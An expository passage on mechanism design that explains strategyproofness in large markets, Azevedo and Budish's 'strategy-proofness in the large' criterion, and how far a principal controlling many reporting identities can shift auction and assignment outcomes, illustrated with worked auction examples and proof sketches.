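# Strategyproofness in large markets when one party controls many reports

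## Truthful reporting, large markets and who controls the reports

In economic theory, a *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports of their preferences into an allocation of goods and, if money is involved, payments. Auctions and school-admission procedures are examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a mechanism more generally as a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, which makes an ordinary market a mechanism too. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if truthful reporting is best for each participant, whatever the others report.

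Many useful mechanisms are not strategyproof in small markets but come close in large ones, because one report among thousands hardly changes the outcome. This reasoning assumes that every report comes from a different person. But a firm may bid through many accounts, and on a blockchain anyone can open new ones at almost no cost. When one party chooses many reports together, it is less clear that the market's size still protects against false reports.

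### A sale of two units

Suppose a seller offers two identical units in a uniform-price auction. The highest bids win, and every winner pays the same price per unit, here the highest losing bid (or zero if no bid loses). Ana wants two units and values each at 60. Ben wants one and values it at 40. A buyer's *type* is her private information, in this case how many units she wants and what they are worth to her. Her *report* is the type she states to the mechanism, and a *misreport* is a report that differs from her true type.

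If both buyers report truthfully, the bids are 60, 60 and 40. Ana wins both units at a price of 40 each, for a gain of 2 × (60 − 40) = 40. If she reports that she wants only one unit, two bids remain for two units, so no bid loses and the price falls to zero. She then gets one unit free, for a gain of 60, so the auction is not strategyproof.

Economists call this demand reduction. In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) explain that a buyer's bid on the pivotal unit sets the price of all the other units she wins, so she has reason to bid her full value on the first unit and less on later ones. In one of their examples, two buyers compete for two units, and each buyer's value per unit is a random draw between 0 and 100. In one equilibrium, both bid truthfully on one unit and zero on the other. The seller then earns nothing, and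 each buyer gets one unit even though one of them values both units more than the other does. The same auction also has an efficient equilibrium in which both buyers bid truthfully on both units.

A Vickrey auction would remedy this for Ana and Ben, because what a buyer pays for the units she wins depends on the other buyers' losing bids, which she cannot influence. Ana would pay a total of 40 for her two units, and understating her demand would only make her lose one of them.

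In other settings, exact strategyproofness requires giving up too much. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when people exchange goods they already own, no strategyproof mechanism always reaches an allocation that is both Pareto-efficient (no reallocation would help one trader without hurting another) and individually rational (nobody ends up worse off than with the goods she brought). *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) traces his work to the debate over whether a planned economy could draw out information scattered among many people.

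Later, Hurwicz and Walker (1990) showed in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* that under any continuous strategyproof mechanism of this kind, every list of preferences has others arbitrarily close to it at which the allocation is inefficient, so the failure is not limited to unusual cases. According to *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995), trade is still possible, but only at a finite number of proportions specified in advance.

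### Why size should help

The argument from size applies to *anonymous* mechanisms, in which a participant's outcome depends only on her own report and on the *empirical distribution*, the fraction of all reports that are of each type. Suppose 300 of 1,000 buyers report that they want two units and 700 report that they want one. If one buyer switches her report from two units to one, the fractions move from 0.300 and 0.700 to 0.299 and 0.701. In general, changing one of n reports lowers one fraction by 1/n and raises another by 1/n. If prices respond smoothly to these fractions, one participant's false report barely changes prices when n is large.

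The idea goes back at least to Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. They found that a consumer can generally gain by misstating her demand, but that the gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that either of two conditions holds. Either the economy grows by replication, which adds copies of the same consumers, or the growing economies approach a limit at which equilibrium prices do not jump when the economy changes slightly.

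Some such condition is necessary because a tiny shift in the distribution of reports can produce a large shift in price. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives the example of an auction with exactly two units per bidder, in which all bidders but one report a demand for two units at $100. If the remaining bidder also asks for two units, demand equals supply and the price is $100. She can lower the price to zero by asking for one unit instead, however large the market is.

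As a market grows, one participant's report becomes less likely to change the price, but this probability falls more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of participants. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) studies an electricity market in which a consumer profits from under-reporting only if it moves the price. That happens only when the total of the other reports is close to a step in the supply curve. The probability of this is of order 1/√n, and the largest possible gain shrinks at the same rate. With 10,000 participants, 1/√n is 0.01, while 1/n is 0.0001.

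### Growing markets and the continuum

Theorists model a large market either as a sequence of finite markets in which the number of traders, n, grows, or as a single market with infinitely many traders. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) argued for the second approach because one participant's influence is never mathematically negligible when the number of participants is finite. He represented traders as the points of the interval from 0 to 1 and replaced sums with integrals. Changing a function at one point does not change its integral, so a single trader has exactly zero influence.

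For this to work, the set of traders must be *non-atomic*. An atom is a set of positive weight that contains no smaller set of positive weight, such as a single trader who has positive weight. In a continuum, "non-atomic" therefore means that no single trader has any weight. Every participant in a finite market has some weight, so the nearest equivalent to a trader with no weight is one whose weight tends to zero as the market grows.

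In *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, Hammond (1998) connects the two approaches by interpreting a continuum economy as the limit of larger and larger random samples of individuals. But the limit loses information that matters when one party controls several reports. Hammond points out that any finite group has weight zero in the continuum. An owner of ten accounts therefore looks the same there as an owner of one. An owner whose number of accounts grows as √n also has weight zero in the limit, although in each finite market she can shift the distribution of reports √n times as far as a single participant can.

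Rules that depend on exact counts also behave differently in the limit. The rules in *Market tallies* (2026) use whole-number counts of reports and remain sensitive to a change of one unit however large the market becomes. A continuum model can be adapted to represent individuals. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) represents one consumer by a set of arbitrarily small but positive weight. The weight has to be arbitrarily small because a real consumer's share, 1/N, falls below any fixed minimum δ > 0 once N exceeds 1/δ. For a principal with many reports, a sequence of growing markets is more informative than a continuum model because it shows how fast her share falls as well as its limit.

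### Identities and principals

An *identity* is one reporting account, which the mechanism treats as a separate participant. A *principal* is the real party who owns one or more identities and chooses all their reports. The distinction comes from *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025), where each identity has exactly one owner. If a principal owns k of the n identities in a market, her *identity share* is k/n. When she picks false reports for several of them for a common gain, she makes a *coordinated misreport*, which shifts the empirical distribution by at most k/n. A *coalition*, by contrast, is a group of separate agents, each with their own preferences, who have to agree on what to report.

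Guarantees for large markets generally don't cover a party that controls many reports. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that existing guarantees, including Azevedo and Budish's, limit the incentive to misreport for each agent separately. A limit on what each identity can gain alone doesn't determine how much their common owner can gain by changing their reports together.

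Nag calls a principal *non-atomic* if her identity share tends to zero as the market grows. The table follows three principals who each start with 10 of 100 identities.

| Identities owned (k) | Share when n = 100 | Share when n = 10,000 | Share when n = 1,000,000 | Non-atomic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every market | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | Yes |
| √n | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| n/10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |

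In a market of 100, all three principals control ten identities. A share is *vanishing* if, for any positive threshold, it stays below that threshold from some market size onward. A share can vanish even as the number of identities grows. When the market grows from 100 to a million, the principal with √n identities goes from 10 to 1,000, while her share falls from 10% to 0.1%. The definition also doesn't specify how large the market must be for a share to fall below a given threshold. The principal with ten identities falls below 0.1% once n passes 10,000, but the principal with √n does so only once n passes a million. The principal with a constant tenth resembles the traders Aumann excluded from his continuum. His example was General Motors, and he thought such markets would be better described by a mixed model, in which some traders are points and others are individually significant.

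With many principals, the largest share of identities held by any one of them must tend to zero as the market grows, which is the condition Nag uses. Requiring this of each principal separately is too weak, because a different principal might hold a tenth of the identities in each market, with its share tending to zero in later markets. Every principal's share would then tend to zero even though some principal always held a tenth.

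A market with many participants can still be concentrated. US Treasury auctions draw many bidders, but Ausubel and colleagues report that the top five typically buy nearly half of an issue. This figure is their share of the quantity sold, which can differ widely from their share of the reports.

### When does the gain vanish?

In a mechanism that passes Azevedo and Budish's test for a single agent, a principal with one identity gains almost nothing by lying when the market size n is large. For a principal with kₙ identities, Gₙ denotes the most she can gain from any coordinated misreport, compared with reporting truthfully for all of them. The question is whether Gₙ tends to zero whenever kₙ/n does. Nag answers yes for BRACE, a mechanism for trading bundles of indivisible goods at computed prices without real money, under assumptions about how smoothly demand and utility respond. In general,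 the answer depends on how one models the market and measures the gain.

Some features of the market have to stay fixed as n rises. Azevedo and Budish fix the possible types and the outcomes open to one agent, and in their auction supply grows in proportion to the number of bidders. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* fixes the set of goods and the size of the largest bundle but does not restrict the supply of each good. Both approaches limit how much an agent can request in a single report. Without such a limit, identity share would be a poor guide to influence. If the largest permitted order grew with the market, a buyer with one identity could request a tenth of the supply in every market, and she would keep her influence over the price even as her identity share approached zero.

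Whether the gain from misreporting vanishes as the market grows also depends on whether it is counted per identity or per principal. Suppose a principal misreports through k identities, which lowers the price by k/n dollars, and each identity still buys one unit. Each identity saves k/n dollars, so the principal saves k²/n. If she owns ten identities, both amounts approach zero as n grows. With √n identities, the saving per identity is 1/√n, which still approaches zero, but her total saving is one dollar however large the market is. Nag's definition counts the gain per principal, which is the right count for predicting whether she will lie.

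Finally, the market determines a principal's share of identities unless she can create new ones, in which case she chooses her share. With one identity among 1,000, she needs only 110 more to hold a tenth of the enlarged total (111 of 1,110). An identity whose owner has at least one other is a *Sybil*. When she can create identities, assuming a vanishing share means assuming that something, such as a cost per identity, stops her from creating them in bulk. Creating an identity also differs from misreporting through an existing one, because a new identity has no true type of its own to misstate.

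For identities that already exist, the argument for safety has three steps. First, a coordinated misreport changes k of the n reports, so it shifts the empirical distribution by at most k/n. Second, that shift must have only a small effect on prices, which fails when demand exactly equals supply at $100. Third, the price change must be worth little to the principal, and it is worth more to her the more she trades. A lie can also be profitable when prices don't change, as in auctions where each winner pays her own bid.

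## Azevedo and Budish's test for a single agent

Exact strategyproofness often requires giving up too much, so Azevedo and Budish proposed a weaker criterion for large markets, *strategy-proofness in the large* (SP-L). A mechanism is SP-L if, in a large enough market, an agent who knows how others tend to report, but not exactly what they reported, can gain almost nothing by lying.

### The definition

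The definition covers mechanisms that have a rule for every market size n. The set of possible types is finite, and both this set and the set of outcomes open to one agent stay fixed as n grows. An agent's utility is between 0 and 1 and depends only on her own type and outcome.

Consider an agent whose true type is t. The reports of the other n − 1 agents are independent draws from one probability distribution m over types, or *i.i.d.* for short (independent and identically distributed). Let Uₙ(t′ | t, m) be the utility she can expect if she reports t′. The mechanism is SP-L if, for every full-support distribution m and every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀ and all types t and t′,

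Uₙ(t | t, m) ≥ Uₙ(t′ | t, m) − ε.

*Full support* means that every type has a positive probability. If ε is 0.01, the agent can gain at most a hundredth of the utility scale by lying. She judges her report *interim*, averaging over everything the others might report. Strategyproofness is an *ex post* condition, judged against each list of reports separately.

The threshold n₀ may depend on m as well as on ε, so there may be no single market size that is large enough for all distributions. In the uniform-price auction with two units per bidder, suppose 1,000 bidders each report a demand for two units at $100 with probability 99.9%. The chance that all 999 opponents of a given bidder make this report is about 37%, and she can then cut the price from $100 to zero by asking for one unit. If the probability of this report is 99.99%, the chance is also about 37% in a market of 10,000 bidders. For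 any fixed full-support m, her chance of being decisive still tends to zero as the market grows.

The agent may also be unsure which distribution is correct. Suppose she thinks demand will be either strong or weak, and that reports are i.i.d. in each case. Reporting truthfully is nearly optimal for her once n exceeds the thresholds for both cases. The same reasoning works for any finite number of cases, so SP-L applies to much vaguer beliefs than its definition suggests.

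The definition also assumes that the opponents' reports are independent of one another, which they are not if one principal chooses several of them.

### Stronger and weaker criteria

SP-L lies between two older criteria. The difference is in the opponents' reports against which truth must be nearly optimal in a large market.

| Criterion | Truth must be nearly optimal against |
|---|---|
| Ex post approximate strategyproofness | Every possible list of opponents' reports |
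| SP-L | I.i.d. reports from any full-support distribution |
| Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility | The one distribution of reports that everyone knows to be correct |

The Bayes-Nash criterion assumes that participants share correct knowledge of the distribution and are sophisticated enough to use it. Azevedo and Budish note that many economists find these assumptions unrealistic. An SP-L mechanism requires less of participants. If working out the best lie takes an agent any fixed amount of effort, then in a large enough market she does better to report truthfully and save the effort.

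The ex post criterion is harder to meet. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* gives a version for mechanisms that assign bundles by lottery. For any bundle x, lying may raise an agent's chance of getting something at least as good as x by at most a small amount, whatever the others report and whatever the supply of each good. Uniform-price auctions and stable matching mechanisms are SP-L but fail this test. Only one of the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L passes it.

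Coin tosses show why averaging matters so much. As the number of tosses of a fair coin grows, any one toss has less effect on the probability that heads win a majority. But if the other tosses split evenly, the remaining one decides the majority, however many there are. An ex post criterion must hold even in that case, while an interim criterion weights it by its small probability.

Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*, give a guarantee that falls between the ex post criterion and SP-L. They construct a mechanism in which truthful reporting is nearly optimal against the opponents' actual reports, provided that the market is large and the reports and supplies are close to those of a reference economy. The designer has to specify that economy in advance. SP-L does not require this, but its guarantee holds only on average over the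 opponents' reports.

### Uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions

Azevedo and Budish illustrate the definition with an auction of identical units, in which each bidder reports a value per unit and the largest number of units she can use. The market-clearing price is the highest price at which demand is at least as large as supply. Bidders who report a value above the price get all the units they asked for, those exactly at the price share what remains by lottery, and those below it get none.

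Suppose opponents' reports are distributed so that expected demand exceeds supply at $40 but falls short of it at $41. In a large market, the price is then almost certainly $40. Take a bidder who can use three units and values each at $60.

In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays $40 per unit, so reporting truthfully gives her a gain of 3 × $20 = $60. Reporting any other value above $40 changes nothing. If she reports a value below $40, she wins nothing, and if she understates her demand, she loses $20 for each unit she leaves out. A lie can help her only if it moves the price, and the chance of that vanishes as n grows, even when expected demand exactly equals supply. The uniform-price auction is therefore SP-L.

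In a pay-as-bid auction, the same bidders win the same units, but each winner pays her own bid. If our bidder reports $60, she pays $60 per unit and gains nothing. If she reports $41, she still wins three units and gains 3 × $19 = $57. She gains this without moving the price, and the gain does not shrink as the market grows, so the auction is not SP-L. Azevedo and Budish call such a mechanism *manipulable in the large*.

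To lie profitably in the pay-as-bid auction, a bidder needs only a good guess at the clearing price, which many bidders can make. In the uniform-price auction, she has to know that her own demand will be decisive.

Azevedo and Budish use the two-units-at-$100 case to show why the definition needs full support. If a bidder is certain that all the others will report this type, averaging over their reports changes nothing, and she can still push the price to zero. Some uncertainty about the others may not prevent this. Suppose each opponent offers either $100 or $200 with equal probability, always for two units. Total demand at $100 still exactly equals supply, so with high probability she can again lower the price from $100 to zero. She is uncertain only about bids above the price, which do not affect it.

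In their last variation, opponents each ask for four units and bid either $100 or $25 with equal probability, while supply remains two units per bidder. The price is $100 if there are enough $100 bids to use up the supply, and $25 otherwise. With 1,000 opponents, one bidder can change the price only if exactly 500 of them bid $100, which has a probability of about 2.5%. With 100,000 opponents, the probability is about 0.25%. This distribution doesn't have full support, but reporting truthfully is still nearly optimal in a large market because the bidder is uncertain about the bids that set the price. So full support is not always necessary, though it is sufficient. Azevedo and Budish use it as a simple way to exclude agents with implausibly detailed knowledge of others' reports.

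### From envy to incentives

A mechanism is *envy-free* if no participant prefers another's outcome to her own, judged by the reported preferences. The uniform-price auction is envy-free because everyone faces the same price and gets what she would choose at that price. The pay-as-bid auction is not, because a bidder who pays $60 per unit for three units would prefer the outcome of someone who pays $41 per unit for three.

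In 1979, Peter Hammond showed that envy-freeness implies strategyproofness in an exchange economy with a continuum of traders, as Azevedo and Budish recount. A single trader has no influence in such an economy, so by reporting another type she only obtains that type's outcome. If she does not envy that type, she has no reason to lie. Echenique and colleagues describe this result in terms of menus, where each agent in effect chooses from a menu that does not depend on her own characteristics. In a finite market, a false report can also change the menu, so any proof for finite markets has to bound this effect.

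Envy-freeness restricts how a mechanism can redistribute wealth. In *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, Hammond (2004) considers a continuum economy with smoothly varying preferences. Everyone trades at the same prices, but some people may receive transfers. He shows that no type prefers another type's trades if and only if the transfer does not depend on a person's private type. For example, if people who reported a taste for wine received extra money, people with almost the same tastes would also report a taste for wine.

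The connection also runs from incentives to envy. *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2003) shows that if an allocation rule can be closely approximated by mechanisms that give agents no reason to lie, any envy must vanish as the economy grows. In a large economy, an agent can get almost the same outcome as someone else by reporting that person's type, so if she has no reason to do so, she cannot envy that person by much. The theorem assumes that the rule treats identical agents alike, that outcomes converge as the economy grows, and that agents still have no reason to lie if they learn facts relevant to everyone. It covers envy only between agents with the same publicly observable characteristics, so a buyer may still envy a seller.

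### Theorem 1

Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 extends Hammond's link to finite markets and says how quickly the gain from lying falls. Every anonymous, envy-free mechanism is SP-L. For any full-support m and any small η > 0, there is a constant C such that no agent can expect to gain more than

C × n^(−1/2 + η)

from a false report. The η can be as small as one likes, so the rate is practically 1/√n.

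The theorem also covers mechanisms that are *envy-free but for tie-breaking*. Such a mechanism gives participants lottery numbers, and nobody envies anyone whose number is worse than her own. One example is random serial dictatorship, in which participants pick their favourite remaining object in a random order, so a participant may envy someone who picked before her but not someone who picked after her. For these mechanisms the bound is C × n^(−1/4 + η).

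Ignoring η and the constants, the bound for a market of 10,000 participants is 0.01 at the faster rate and 0.1 at the slower one. At the slower rate, the market would need 100 million participants to reach 0.01. But these are upper bounds, and the true gain may be much smaller. In random serial dictatorship it is zero, because nobody can do better than to pick her favourite remaining object.

### Why the gain vanishes

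The proof for envy-free mechanisms, which Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, set out in full, divides the gain from lying into two parts. Let μ be the empirical distribution of all n reports, including the agent's own. Let P(μ | t′) be the probability of μ if she reports t′. Finally, let v(t′, μ) be the value to her, given her true type t, of what the mechanism gives to someone who reports t′ when the empirical distribution is μ. Her expected gain from reporting t′ instead of t is

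Σ P(μ | t′) v(t′, μ) − Σ P(μ | t) v(t, μ),

where the sums run over all possible μ. Adding and subtracting Σ P(μ | t) v(t′, μ) gives

Σ P(μ | t) [v(t′, μ) − v(t, μ)] + Σ [P(μ | t′) − P(μ | t)] v(t′, μ).

The sum before the plus sign measures envy, which is what she would gain by swapping her outcome for that of a type-t′ agent while the distribution of reports stayed the same. The sum after the plus sign measures influence, which is what she would gain by changing how likely different distributions are.

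In an envy-free mechanism, the envy part cannot be positive if at least one other agent reports t′. If none does, there is nobody to compare her with, and she might get a better outcome by reporting t′. This happens with probability (1 − m(t′))ⁿ⁻¹, which falls exponentially as n grows. If one agent in a hundred reports t′ on average, the probability is about 0.00004 in a market of 1,000.

The remaining part, influence, is at most the sum of the absolute differences |P(μ | t′) − P(μ | t)| over all μ, because v lies between 0 and 1. Azevedo and Budish call this sum ΔP and state in Lemma A.1 that it is at most a constant times n^(−1/2 + η).

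A small case shows why. Suppose that 100 agents each report a demand for either one unit or two, and that each of an agent's 99 opponents is equally likely to report either. How likely are exactly 51 reports of two units? If the agent herself reports two, then 50 of the others must do so. If she reports one, then 51 of them must. The outcome is 51/49 times, or about 1.04 times, as likely in the first case as in the second. In general,

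P(μ | t′) / P(μ | t) = [μ(t′)/m(t′)] / [μ(t)/m(t)].

This *likelihood ratio* is 1 when the fractions of agents who report t and t′ equal their expected values m(t) and m(t′), and close to 1 when the fractions are near those values. An observer who saw only the empirical distribution would then learn almost nothing about which of the two reports the agent made.

Outcomes with fractions far from their expected values could have ratios far from 1, but they are rare. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that the chance of either fraction being more than δ + 1/n away from its expected value is at most 4 exp(−2(n − 1)δ²). Adding up the likely and unlikely outcomes, the proof obtains

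ΔP ≤ C(δ + 1/n) + 8 exp(−2(n − 1)δ²)

for large n, where C is a constant that depends on m.

A smaller δ keeps the likelihood ratio closer to 1 but leaves more outcomes outside the range. If δ were 1/√n, the exponential term would stay near 8 exp(−2), or about 1.1, and the bound would not shrink to zero. The theorem therefore uses the slightly larger δ = n^(−1/2 + η), where the only purpose of η is to make the exponential term vanish. That term then falls faster than any power of n, so the bound falls at the rate n^(−1/2 + η).

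In the one-or-two-units case, ΔP can be calculated exactly. It is about 0.16 with 100 agents and 0.016 with 10,000, so it falls tenfold when the market grows a hundredfold.

Full support matters because the likelihood ratio formula divides by m(t) and m(t′). If all opponents are certain to report two units at $100, a bidder who asks for one unit produces an empirical distribution that could not have arisen from a truthful report. ΔP is then 2, its maximum, in a market of any size.

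For mechanisms that are envy-free but for tie-breaking, the envy part can be positive, so the proof also divides the range of lottery numbers into K equal intervals. If the lottery numbers of type-t agents and of type-t′ agents are both spread almost evenly over the intervals, the average envy between the types is at most 3/K, because type-t agents in one interval envy nobody in the intervals below. With N agents of the rarer type, the lottery numbers are very likely to be spread evenly enough for a K of about N^(1/4), which gives the slower rate.

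Theorem 1 does not cover a principal with several identities, because both parts of its proof concern one agent with one report. The envy part compares one agent's outcome with another's, and Lemma A.1 measures the influence of a single changed report.

### Which mechanisms pass

Azevedo and Budish use the criterion to sort well-known mechanisms that are not strategyproof.

| Problem | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
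|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one object each | Boston mechanism, adaptive Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial, Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
| Assigning several objects each | Bidding points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, generalised Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
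| Two-sided matching | Priority match | Deferred acceptance |
| Other | | Walrasian mechanism, double auctions |

Most of the SP-L mechanisms are envy-free for the same reason as the uniform-price auction. In the Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudomarket, for example, everyone receives the same budget of artificial money and buys chances of getting each object at common prices. Each participant could have bought what any other bought, so nobody envies anyone else's purchase. Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes gives participants slightly different random budgets, so it is envy-free except for tie-breaking. Deferred acceptance, the Gale-Shapley procedure for stable matching, is also envy-free except for tie-breaking. Probabilistic serial, in which agents acquire shares of their favourite available objects at equal speed, is the only one that also passes the ex post test.

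Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*, give examples of lies that still benefit an agent in a market of any size under the manipulable mechanisms. One of these, the Boston mechanism for school places, fills each school first with students who ranked it first. Suppose schools A and B each have room for one sixth of the students, and two thirds rank A first and one third rank B first. Both schools fill up in the first round, so a student has a 1/4 chance of getting into A if she ranks it first and a 1/2 chance of getting into B if she ranks that first. If she values A at 1 and B at 0.8, ranking A first truthfully gives her an expected value of 0.25 and ranking B first gives her 0.4, so she can find the beneficial lie knowing only her own values and how popular the schools are.

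In the Harvard Business School draft, students take turns receiving one course at a time based on the rankings they submitted, and the order of turns reverses each round. In the appendix's example, course A fills up by early in the second round, while B stays available until late in that round. A student who likes B best and A second gets B but misses A if she ranks them truthfully. If she ranks A first, she gets both.

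The bidding points auction gives each student a budget of points to divide among courses. When a student likes three courses equally and each requires two thirds of her budget, she gets none of them if she spreads her points evenly, but she gets one if she puts all her points on it.

### Evidence from the field

For each mechanism in the manipulable column, Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that participants misreport in practice. In school choice under the Boston mechanism, sophisticated parents rank a less popular school high. Others waste their top choices on popular schools they cannot get, and some of their children receive no school on their list. At Harvard Business School, Budish and Cantillon compared students' submitted rankings with their true preferences. They found that misreporting left students worse off than if everyone had reported truthfully, and that some students misreported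 in ways that were not best for themselves.

The strongest evidence on auctions comes from government securities. Hortaçsu and McAdams found considerable *bid shading* (bidding below one's true value) in pay-as-bid auctions. Studies by Kastl and by Hortaçsu and colleagues found negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. Theorem 1 does not explain negligible shading in so small a market, since 1/√13 is about 0.28 even before multiplying by a constant. Countries that use uniform-price auctions also score better on indices of economic freedom, but this is weaker evidence because the correlation could have many causes.

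In labour markets, Alvin Roth found that clearinghouses using priority matching tended to fail, while those using variants of deferred acceptance tended to succeed. Roth attributed this to stability: deferred acceptance leaves no employer and worker who would both rather be matched with each other than accept their assignments. Azevedo and Budish observe that deferred acceptance is also SP-L and priority matching is not, so Roth's evidence cannot show whether stability or SP-L explains the difference.

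A good incentive property does not guarantee honest reports either. A survey of participants in the US medical residency match found that some doctors misreported their preferences, even though truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for them. Laboratory experiments have also found misreporting in strategyproof mechanisms, though less than in easily manipulable ones. Overall, the field evidence supports the claim that mechanisms outside the SP-L class lead to harmful misreporting. Azevedo and Budish describe the record of mechanisms inside the class as positive but incomplete.

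We can seldom tell from the theory whether a given market is large enough. Double auctions are an exception. Rustichini and colleagues showed that with uniformly distributed values and one unit per trader, six buyers and sellers are enough to bring the outcome within one percent of full efficiency. The Wharton School adopted an SP-L mechanism for allocating courses and told each student that, as one of 1,600, they could not influence the clearing prices, which is reasonable advice for a student who acts alone.

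Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 2 shows that if a manipulable mechanism's equilibrium outcomes vary continuously with participants' beliefs and reports, some SP-L mechanism produces approximately the same outcomes in large markets, so replacing the original can keep its good outcomes.

### Why every anonymous voting rule passes

In an election, everyone gets the same outcome, so nobody can envy anyone else. By Theorem 1, every anonymous voting rule is therefore SP-L, including rules that are easy to manipulate in a small committee. In a large electorate, one voter's ballot has almost no effect on the result, so she has no reason to lie and hardly any reason to tell the truth. A bidder in a uniform-price auction also has almost no effect on the price, but her report largely determines what she gets at that price.

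Projects that benefit everyone, such as a public park, are similar. If people's payments depend on what they say the park is worth to them, they have reason to understate its value, since one report hardly affects whether the park gets built. Jackson and Kremer derive from their theorem that everyone must pay the same amount in the limit. If the mechanism must also leave nobody worse off and has no outside funding, the project never goes ahead in a large economy.

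To separate markets from voting, Azevedo and Budish define a stronger criterion, *strict SP-L*. A mechanism meets it if it is SP-L and, for every type t, there are a false report t′ and a full-support distribution m for which reporting t is better than reporting t′ by an amount that does not vanish as n grows. All the SP-L mechanisms in their classification meet this condition. In the auction with a price of $40, a bidder who values units at $60 loses her whole gain if she reports a value of $30. Voting rules fail the condition because the difference a voter's ballot makes to her vanishes as n grows.

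Strict SP-L excludes voting rules but does not rank them. To rank them, Gabriel Carroll compares how fast the gain from misreporting falls as the electorate grows. Two rules for which this gain approaches zero can still differ greatly in how much a voter can gain in an electorate of a given size.

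## How far a group of reports can shift the outcome

Theorem 1 holds because a single report hardly affects how likely each empirical distribution is. When a principal chooses k reports together, their effects can add up. If k is much smaller than √n, each of her identities still gains almost nothing in an envy-free mechanism. A larger group can gain a lot, even with a vanishing share of the reports, if the outcome jumps at a distribution of reports that is likely to occur.

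### From one report to k

Suppose a principal owns k of the n identities, and the other n − k reports are independent draws from a full-support distribution m. Let a = (a₁, …, aₖ) be her truthful reports and b = (b₁, …, bₖ) the false reports she is considering. Azevedo and Budish state Lemma A.1 for one report, but a version for k reports follows from it in a few lines.

Let the principal move from a to b by changing one report at a time. While she changes report j, her other k − 1 reports stay the same and only add fixed numbers to the counts of some types. The rest is a market of n − k + 1 reports, in which one agent switches from aⱼ to bⱼ and everyone else's report is a draw from m. By the lemma, this switch changes the probabilities of the possible empirical distributions by a total of at most C(n − k + 1)^(−1/2 + η). The combined change over k switches cannot exceed the sum of the separate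 changes, so

Σ |P(μ | b) − P(μ | a)| ≤ k × C × (n − k + 1)^(−1/2 + η).

The small η comes from the method of proof, and a different method removes it. Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, calculate how much one player can influence an anonymous game when each player's chosen action has a small chance of being replaced by a random one. A draw from a full-support distribution has the same structure, because it is equivalent to picking a type uniformly at random with some probability and drawing from another distribution otherwise. Their result implies that if every type has a probability of at least q, one report changes the sum by at most about 2/√(πnq) in a large market. For k reports, the bound is about 2k/√(π(n − k)q).

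The table shows this for 10,000 participants who each report demand for one or two units with equal probability. The group switches all its reports from one unit to two. The sum cannot exceed 2.

| Reports changed | Upper bound on the sum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 2 (no restriction) | 1.995 |

The figures show that a better proof could not remove the √n threshold. The number of participants who ask for two units has a standard deviation of about 50. Ten changed reports are too few to notice against this variation, but with 300 changed reports, someone who saw only the totals could almost always tell which of the two lists the group had submitted.

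By the same reasoning, a large principal does not give small agents a reason to lie, though she may have one herself. Suppose she owns a tenth of all n identities and chooses their reports without knowing anyone else's. For a small agent, those reports only add fixed numbers to the counts, and the remaining reports are still independent draws. The small agent's influence is then of order 1/√(0.9n), so in an envy-free mechanism the agent still has almost nothing to gain from lying.

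### From influence to gain

To turn this into a limit on the principal's gain, suppose her payoff is the sum of what her identities receive, and each identity's outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to her. A principal who wants a left shoe through one identity and the right shoe through another does not fit this assumption.

The gain of each identity then splits into envy and influence, as it does for a single agent. In an envy-free mechanism, the envy part can be positive only if nobody else reports bⱼ, which has a probability of at most (1 − m(bⱼ))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The influence part is at most half the sum in the bound above, because the identity can profit only from distributions that become more likely, and these account for half of the total change. Each identity therefore gains at most about

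k/√(π(n − k)q),

plus a term that falls exponentially as n − k grows. With 10,000 participants and two equally likely types, this is 0.08 for a principal with 10 identities, or 8% of the utility scale. For a principal with 100 identities it is 0.80, which is hardly a restriction.

Her total gain can be k times her gain per identity, so the bound on it is of order k²/√n. This bound tends to zero only if k grows more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is 10 in a market of 10,000 and about 32 in a market of a million. If k grows faster than the fourth root but more slowly than the square root, the gain per identity tends to zero, but the bound allows the total to remain large. Nag uses the total gain in his definition of SP-L for principals, so the argument covers only very small groups under that definition.

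### Larger groups and continuity

A group much larger than √n detectably shifts the totals, but the shift is small if the group makes up a small share of the reports. How much the shift changes the outcome depends on how sensitive the outcome is to the totals.

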